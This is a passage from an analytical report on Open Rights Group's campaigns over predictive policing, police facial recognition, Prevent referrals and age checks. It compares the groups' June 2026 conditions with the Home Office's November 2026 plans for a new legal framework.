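For example, suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send 10 patrols to one and 20 to the other. If each patrol records five offences, the records will show 50 in the first district and 100 in the second, and an algorithm using them would rate the second as having twice as much crime. If commanders divide next year's patrols in the same proportion, the records will be the same and the error will persist without growing. If they send all 30 patrols to the district with the higher score, the gap will widen to 150 recorded offences there and none in the other.

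Biased records are enough to sustain bias in crime forecasts, but whether that bias grows depends on how the police use the forecasts. The type of crime also matters. Officers find drug possession largely by searching people, so the figures depend on where they patrol. Burglary records depend less on patrols because victims usually report the crime themselves, although some communities report less than others.

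The argument also applies to live facial recognition. The Met chooses many of its camera sites based on recorded crime rates, so any bias in those records can affect whom it scans, even if the software treats every face equally.

ORG briefly reports the arguments for these tools. Police say the tools help them send officers where they are most needed, and the government says algorithms remove human bias. The government's claim is too strong, since a model trained on biased decisions can reproduce that bias. But an officer's hunch may draw on the same history and is harder to inspect than a model.

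In 2021 the Home Office funded 20 police forces for a programme called Grip. ORG cites Amnesty's finding that there was no conclusive evidence that Grip had any impact on crime. That is a good reason to demand a proper trial before spending more, but it does not show that Grip failed.

Some of ORG's complaints support regulation as much as a ban. It says people who ask whether a tool has profiled them often receive blanket refusals, and it wants the law to require police forces to disclose their systems and notify the people affected. Liberty's *Predictive policing* likewise recommends a traceable record of how each police AI system reaches a decision, and a right to challenge the result.

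### Predicting who will kill

Statewatch uncovered the Ministry of Justice's "Homicide Prediction Project" and said its data would cover people without a conviction and include details of self-harm and domestic abuse. The ministry was still developing the system in April 2025, so ORG was objecting to how officials might use it, and to their using such sensitive records at all.

Murder is rare, which makes it very hard to predict. Suppose the ministry scored 500,000 people, of whom 100 would go on to kill someone. A remarkably good tool might identify 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else. It would still flag about 5,000 people who would never kill anyone, and fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right.

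Most alerts from a live facial recognition system can also be false, but an officer can check each one in a few seconds by comparing two pictures. Officers have no similar way to check a prediction about what someone will do in five years. If the authorities intervene and no murder follows, they cannot tell whether they prevented one or intervened against someone harmless.

ORG also says these tools deny people the presumption of innocence. That principle requires the prosecution to prove its case in court, but police routinely investigate people who have not been convicted. The objection is stronger where suspicion rests on someone's address or friends rather than on anything they have done, and it would still apply if the data were unbiased.

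### New clause 30

ORG wanted the ban in a future AI Act or in the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. Siân Berry, a Green MP, tabled a ban as new clause 30 to the bill, with eight other MPs as sponsors. It would have stopped police forces in England and Wales from using automated decisions, profiling or artificial intelligence to assess whether a person or group was likely to offend. It would also have stopped them from predicting offences by profiling people, including by their location or past behaviour.

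On 18 June 2025, Berry spoke in support of the clause, arguing that the technologies had problems beyond accuracy and bias. "At their heart they infringe human rights," she said (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The clause never came to a vote. The policing minister, Diana Johnson, had more than 100 new clauses to answer, apologised for not covering them all, and did not mention this one. The Commons passed the Bill without it that evening, by 312 votes to 95.

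New clause 30 would not have covered ORG's main example, because it applied to police forces and not to the Ministry of Justice. It might also have allowed software that maps past burglaries without profiling anyone, although the most common crime forecasts are of places. But it was broad enough to stop police using software to rank known domestic abusers by their risk of reoffending, which could help officers decide which victims to protect first. Supporters of a complete ban need to explain why police should make that decision without it.

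In March 2025 ORG and more than 30 other organisations signed a letter warning that the Data Use and Access Bill would let police make solely automated decisions about people using data that isn't specially protected, such as postcodes or regional accents. The bill has since become law.

### Prevent and the watchlists

Prevent relies more on the judgement of teachers, doctors and others than on algorithms, but it faces the same objection, that it acts before anyone has committed an offence. Open Rights Group's *Rising Prevent referrals and the runaway train of mass surveillance* reports more than 10,000 referrals in the year to September 2025, almost 40% more than the year before. Most were for people under 18, and almost 400 were for children under ten.

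Officials did not adopt over 80% of the referrals as cases for Channel, the panel process that arranges support. They still keep the data for at least six years, and Open Rights Group (2024) found that they could keep it for up to 100. A record of an earlier referral may help officials notice a pattern if the same person is referred again. That might justify keeping some records for a few years, but it hardly justifies keeping a child's record for life after officials decided not to pursue the case.

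ORG learned through a freedom of information request in 2023 that officials could secretly send data about people accepted into Channel to airports, ports and immigration services. This raises the question of whether a Prevent referral could also put someone on a facial recognition watchlist, but it does not show that police have loaded the data into street cameras.

Whether a referral to Prevent meets a police force's criteria probably depends on the force. A referral alone would not meet the Met's criteria for a crime hotspot, but Essex has a broader test, and an officer there could easily decide that someone referred to Prevent presents a risk of harm.

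Police watchlists can include children. Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists* reports that an investigation by Liberty and The Times found under-18s had featured at least 1,600 times on six forces' systems. Some were under 12. Police may have good reason to look for a missing child, but they would need a very different justification for listing a child because of a Prevent referral.

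### Age checks, schools and the border

Open Rights Group's *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed* (2026) opposes a government proposal to protect under-18s with phone software that blocks nude images. Adults who wanted to turn it off would have to prove their age, which could mean giving biometric data or an official identity document to a company that the government has declined to regulate. ORG would prefer a system that parents could choose to switch on, though this would not protect children whose parents didn't.

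Unlike with facial recognition in the street, the person knows about these checks and takes part in them, and the company need not search for the person on a watchlist. Here ORG is concerned about people having to hand over sensitive data to use an ordinary phone, and about what happens if the company fails to protect that data.

Shoppers who complain about Facewatch depend on the ICO, a regulator that ORG argued in May 2026 "isn't doing its job".

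Some schools use fingerprints or faces to identify pupils, such as when they pay for lunch. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, schools in England and Wales must first get a parent's written consent, respect the child's refusal even if the parent agrees, and offer another way to use the service. These rules largely meet Bridges's objection to police cameras, that nobody had consented, provided the alternative is real and pupils know they can choose it.

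Consent offers much less protection to an asylum seeker, who depends on the Home Office for the right to stay. The department has considered using facial age estimation for people who say they are under 18. The software estimates age from a photograph without identifying anyone, so the privacy objection to mass scanning hardly applies, but an error can have much worse consequences than a brief stop in the street. An error of two years could place a 17-year-old in accommodation with adults or an adult among children.

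## What ORG and its allies ask the law to do

ORG has signed calls for a ban on live facial recognition (LFR), for a halt to its spread, and for a law that would let police use it under strict conditions. A ban would make LFR unlawful, while a moratorium would stop police using it for a time, usually until Parliament had passed a law. Strict conditions would limit police to a short list of purposes and require approval from an independent body. Ministers have promised a law that permits LFR, so they can meet a demand for conditions much more easily than one for a ban.

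### The joint letters

In August 2021 ORG, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and others signed an open letter calling for a ban. They warned that automated measurement of faces affects human dignity, even where no authoritarian state misuses it (copy published by Statewatch, 2021). No safeguard would answer that objection, so it supports a ban more than regulation.

In one week of July 2024, ORG signed three letters with different demands. Big Brother Watch coordinated two of them, which Statewatch's *UK* (2024) reproduces. The first asked ministers in London for "proper regulation" of biometric surveillance, and the second asked the Scottish Government to stop Police Scotland's plans for LFR.

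The third came from Safety Not Surveillance, the coalition that ORG coordinates. Its letter to the home secretary has a section headed "Prohibiting 'predictive policing' & biometric surveillance systems", but the text below calls for a ban only on predictive policing, so a minister could follow the detailed text and still allow LFR. The Safety Not Surveillance coalition (2024) also lists ten safeguards for every system that the law does not prohibit, including a public register, independent assessment and a right to human review.

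The coalition probably wanted to ban predictive policing and biometric surveillance, since Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* page describes the letter as a call for "an outright ban" on both. But the page also says the coalition campaigns to end predictive policing and regulate all other police technology. The letter has no clause on biometric surveillance, so it is unclear whether a ban would cover retrospective searches and handheld checks as well as live cameras.

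The following month, after riots in several English towns, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition. ORG and 26 other groups urged him to drop any plans to expand police use, especially of LFR. Liberty was not among the signatories listed by ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free expression organisation. The groups argued that LFR in public was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The courts have not accepted that it is always incompatible. The groups' main request would still have let forces already using LFR continue.

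The joint statement of June 2026 asked for strict conditions. Two months later, ORG, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and five other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). A halt by one force is closer to a moratorium than to a national ban.

The groups seem to have tailored each request to its recipient. A police force can cancel a deployment, for example, but only Parliament can set conditions for the whole country. ORG was already signing requests for regulation in 2024, so these texts don't show a steady retreat from a ban.

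### Who does what

Liberty backed the *Bridges* case, and Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, was a claimant in the case against the Met. ORG's role is mainly campaigning and coordination. Safety Not Surveillance has 25 partner organisations, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch.

ORG and Big Brother Watch worked together most closely in Scotland. Rice (2019), in *Joint Submission with Big Brother Watch to Justice Sub-Committee*, announced their evidence to a Scottish Parliament inquiry into police facial recognition. The agenda in the Scottish Parliament's *Justice Sub-Committee on Policing* (2019) lists Matthew Rice of ORG and Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch as witnesses in December 2019.

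In February 2020 the sub-committee concluded that LFR was "not fit" for use by Police Scotland, as UK Human Rights Blog's *The Use of Live Facial Recognition Technology in Scotland* (2020) recounts. The police shelved their plans. Open Rights Group's *Police Scotland reject facial recognition technology* points out that the sub-committee echoed the joint submission in calling LFR a "radical departure" from policing by consent. The submission may well have helped, but the sub-committee also heard from others, and ORG is judging its own influence. The word "reject" in ORG's title also proved too strong, because by the summer of 2024 Police Scotland reportedly intended to start using LFR. Those reports prompted the groups to write to the Scottish Government.

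### ORG's own submissions

ORG made detailed proposals in its own name when the Scottish Parliament was considering a bill to create a biometrics commissioner. In Open Rights Group's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner*, it asked for four changes:

- The commissioner should oversee companies and other public bodies that use biometrics on the public, as well as the police.
- The police should have to follow the commissioner's code of practice. The bill only required them to "have regard to" it.
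- Members of the public should be able to complain to the commissioner.
- Facial images should have the same legal protection as DNA and fingerprints.

The last of these affects who can end up on a watchlist, since most watchlist pictures are custody photographs. Scottish law required the police to destroy DNA samples and fingerprints once prosecutors decided not to pursue a case, but it did not cover photographs. An official review had found that Police Scotland held more than a million custody photographs and about 332,000 DNA profiles. ORG blamed the difference on the gap in the law, though some of it may have arisen because police can photograph the same person at each arrest.

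ORG took a harder line in February 2022, in a submission to the Information Commissioner's Office with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The submission, *ICO Technology and Innovation Foresight call for views* (2022), accepts that safeguards can reduce some of the risks of biometrics, but calls remote biometric identification in public places "fundamentally incompatible" with a democratic society, whoever does it and whether they do it live or afterwards. Taken literally, this position would also stop police from using facial recognition to identify a murderer from street CCTV.

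The submission is weaker on the law. ORG and EDRi said the Met was using LFR despite a judgment that had found no legal basis for it. That judgment, *Bridges*, concerned South Wales Police. The court accepted that police had the underlying power to use LFR but found fault with the force's policy.

The Home Office consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026. It is unclear whether ORG sent a response of its own. Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and Statewatch did, but not on ORG's behalf.

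### The conditions of June 2026

The June 2026 statement is the most specific text on facial recognition that ORG has signed. Its 12 signatories, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, called their terms the "minimum, necessary protections" for the new law. Computer Weekly reported these conditions:

- Purposes. Police could use LFR only where there is a threat to life, to find someone they reasonably believe has committed a serious offence, or to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking.
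- Necessity. Police would have to justify the belief that each person they are seeking will be at the location, and to have tried all other ways of finding them.
- Authorisation. A judge or an independent administrative authority would approve each deployment, after seeing documents such as a human rights impact assessment. Urgent deployments would need further written justification.
- Places. Police could not use LFR at schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations or protests.
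- Images. In retrospective searches, police could use only lawfully obtained, up-to-date pictures, and no sketches. They could not search collections scraped from the internet, images from outside the police, or databases that include people who are neither convicted nor under investigation.
- Results. Forces would publish how often they used live and retrospective facial recognition, with the matches, arrests, convictions, wrongful identifications and demographic data.
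- Oversight. An independent body would set standards for accuracy and design, audit police systems, and review both individual deployments and the overall use of LFR.

The necessity condition would change police practice most. The Met's recent watchlists have held 10,000 people or more. If an officer spent five minutes explaining why each person was likely to be on a particular high street, one list would take more than 800 hours. Police would have to cut their lists to a few people they had specific information about, and the usual deployments at crime hotspots would end.

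Independent approval would be less of a burden. The Met carried out 24 operations in the six-month Croydon pilot, about one a week, and a judge could review that many. Review would be harder if every force used LFR daily, but the other conditions would prevent that.

The rule on images would stop police from searching the passport and driving licence databases, which the Home Office had asked about in its consultation. Searching them could help detectives identify a suspect with no police record. Each search would also cover almost every adult in the country, most of whom gave their photograph to travel or drive.

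### Can campaigners seek both a ban and "minimum" safeguards?

A group can consistently call for a ban and propose safeguards as a fallback, as Liberty does. Its petition, *I oppose facial recognition*, says the police "should be banned" from using LFR on the public. It then lists what the law should require "at the very least": independent sign-off, a short list of purposes much like the June statement's, watchlists limited to those purposes, and 14 days' public notice of each deployment.

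Campaigners also have a practical reason to state a fallback. Police already use LFR without a specific Act, and the High Court has upheld the Met's policy. If campaigners asked only for a ban and lost, they would have little say in the rules. The conditions they propose are strict enough to stop most current deployments anyway. The July 2024 letters described the EU's AI Act as an almost total ban, with exceptions for the most serious crimes and a judge's approval required for each use. The June conditions would work similarly, so the choice between "a ban with exceptions" and "permission under strict conditions" may matter less than how many exceptions or conditions the law contains.

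The argument against relying on a judge's approval is that the camera still scans the same crowd, so if it is wrong to scan people whom nobody suspects, approval does not make it right. This is particularly difficult for ORG to answer because it told the Information Commissioner in 2022 that safeguards could not reduce some biometric risks, and gave this use as an example. ORG can hold that view and still prefer a strict law to a loose one, but it cannot consistently call the strict law sufficient.

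A statute may also be hard to reverse. It would give the police an express power from Parliament, which they now lack. A later government could then widen the definition of a "serious offence" or add a purpose without reopening the whole question. Refusing to discuss conditions would not avoid this risk, because police use has already grown quickly without a statute.

ORG's allies divided on this when they answered the Home Office consultation. Big Brother Watch (2026) welcomed the consultation and called it especially urgent because police forces and companies had spread the technology without specific legislation. Its response covers when police should be allowed to use facial recognition and who should authorise and oversee that use. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) covers similar ground, with separate sections on which organisations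 the law should bind and whether police should be able to search other public records. Both groups therefore addressed how to design a law that permits some use.

Privacy International, by contrast, said the law should prohibit live and handheld facial recognition, along with any facial recognition at protests. Safety Not Surveillance, the coalition that ORG coordinates, also says it wants an outright ban on biometric surveillance systems, so the June conditions fall short of the coalition's own demand.

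### How far the government's plans go

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, published on 4 November 2026, promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use these technologies, and a single oversight body to take over and expand existing roles. The accompanying press release gives more detail, and the table compares it with what ORG and the other groups asked for in June.

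| Subject | Joint statement, June 2026 | Home Office release, November 2026 | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Threats to life, serious offences, missing people and certain victims | "Intelligence led and proportionate" use to find wanted people | Partly met, with no list of offences |
| Location | Justified belief that the person sought will be there | Officers believe wanted people "could be present" | Much weaker |
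| Approval | Judge or independent authority for each deployment | Not mentioned | No commitment |
| Excluded places | Schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations, protests | Not mentioned | No commitment |
| Image sources | Limits on databases and picture quality | Not mentioned | No commitment |
| Published results | Uses, matches, arrests, errors and demographics | Not mentioned | No commitment |
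| Testing | Scientific standards set by the oversight body | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Largely met on bias |
| Oversight | Audits and reviews of deployments | Watchdog that advises, scrutinises and can seek injunctions | Partly met |

The difference between "will be" and "could be" is the most important in the table, because someone wanted by the police could be on almost any busy street in London. Unless the bill defines "intelligence led" more narrowly, a force could probably meet that requirement with the crime figures it already uses to choose hotspots. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the minister, Sarah Jones, promised legal "parameters and principles" and said she would not expect police to use LFR over an unpaid parking fine. Theft, minor assault and missed court dates are harder cases.

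One of the government's examples does not clearly fit its own test. The Home Office says police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 were not arrested, and presumably many were not "wanted" in the ordinary sense. Ministers may think these checks are worth making, since seven people were breaking rules meant to protect the public. If so, the law should say openly that police can use LFR to monitor past offenders as well as to find people they want to arrest. The June statement would probably rule out such checks unless police suspected a new serious offence, and its supporters would have to accept that some breaches would go unnoticed.

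The two sides are fairly close on bias. The Home Office says that independent testers have examined the software in the vans it funds, and that forces can start using a new retrospective algorithm "without bias" in 2027. But a good result holds only for the settings tested, so the law would meet the campaigners' concern only if it required a new test, or at least a review, when a force changes those settings.

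The watchdog's power to seek an injunction, a court order to stop a force using the technology, goes further than anything Computer Weekly reported from the June statement. But the Home Office reserves it for "extreme cases" in which a force has failed to comply, so it would be used only after something had gone wrong. The government has so far not offered to have a judge approve each deployment, which would allow the judge to refuse before police scanned anyone.

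The plans also partly match what ORG wanted for Scotland, although they apply to England and Wales. The Home Office promises a code that all police forces "must abide by", which is close to the binding code ORG requested. It also plans a separate legal code for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition to tackle crime, whereas the June statement dealt only with the police.

ORG and EDRi argued in 2022 that shops had no legitimate reason to bar anyone, even a convicted thief, because of a facial recognition match. They went too far, because shopkeepers can generally refuse entry to anyone if they do not discriminate unlawfully. A code would be more useful if it covered who can go on a shop's watchlist and how a wrongly accused customer gets off it. The Home Office has not yet said whether the code will cover either, and the release does not mention a new way for the public to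 complain.

### Reactions and the Police Reform Bill

Privacy groups quoted by TechRadar on the day of the announcement called LFR "an indiscriminate tool". That month, Big Brother Watch was still asking police to halt new deployments until Parliament had legislated. It is unclear whether ORG has responded publicly to the plans.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees part of this field for the government, was more positive. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans, including the codes and the watchdog's compliance powers. He agreed with campaigners that LFR is intrusive and conflicts with fundamental rights, but he wants safeguards that would let police make the best lawful use of it.

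Webster also said the plans lacked detail in several important areas. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each technology was acceptable, whether the watchdog would have enough money, and how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. He had watched recent deployments and seen differences between police forces, which a national code might reduce.

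His question about what will go into the Act and what into the code matters a great deal to ORG and its allies, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. If the limits on purposes and places appear only in the code, a future home secretary could loosen them with much less debate.

The government says its consultation found "strong support" for facial recognition. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of the public. The Home Office also surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales. That survey was designed to be representative, so it is better evidence of public opinion. Even strong support for catching offenders would not determine which offences justify scanning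 a crowd.

The King's Speech in May 2026 confirmed that the new rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill. The Home Office had planned to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks, by early May, but took until November. As of 17 November the government had not introduced the bill in Parliament, so neither campaigners nor police could yet see the wording of the new powers.
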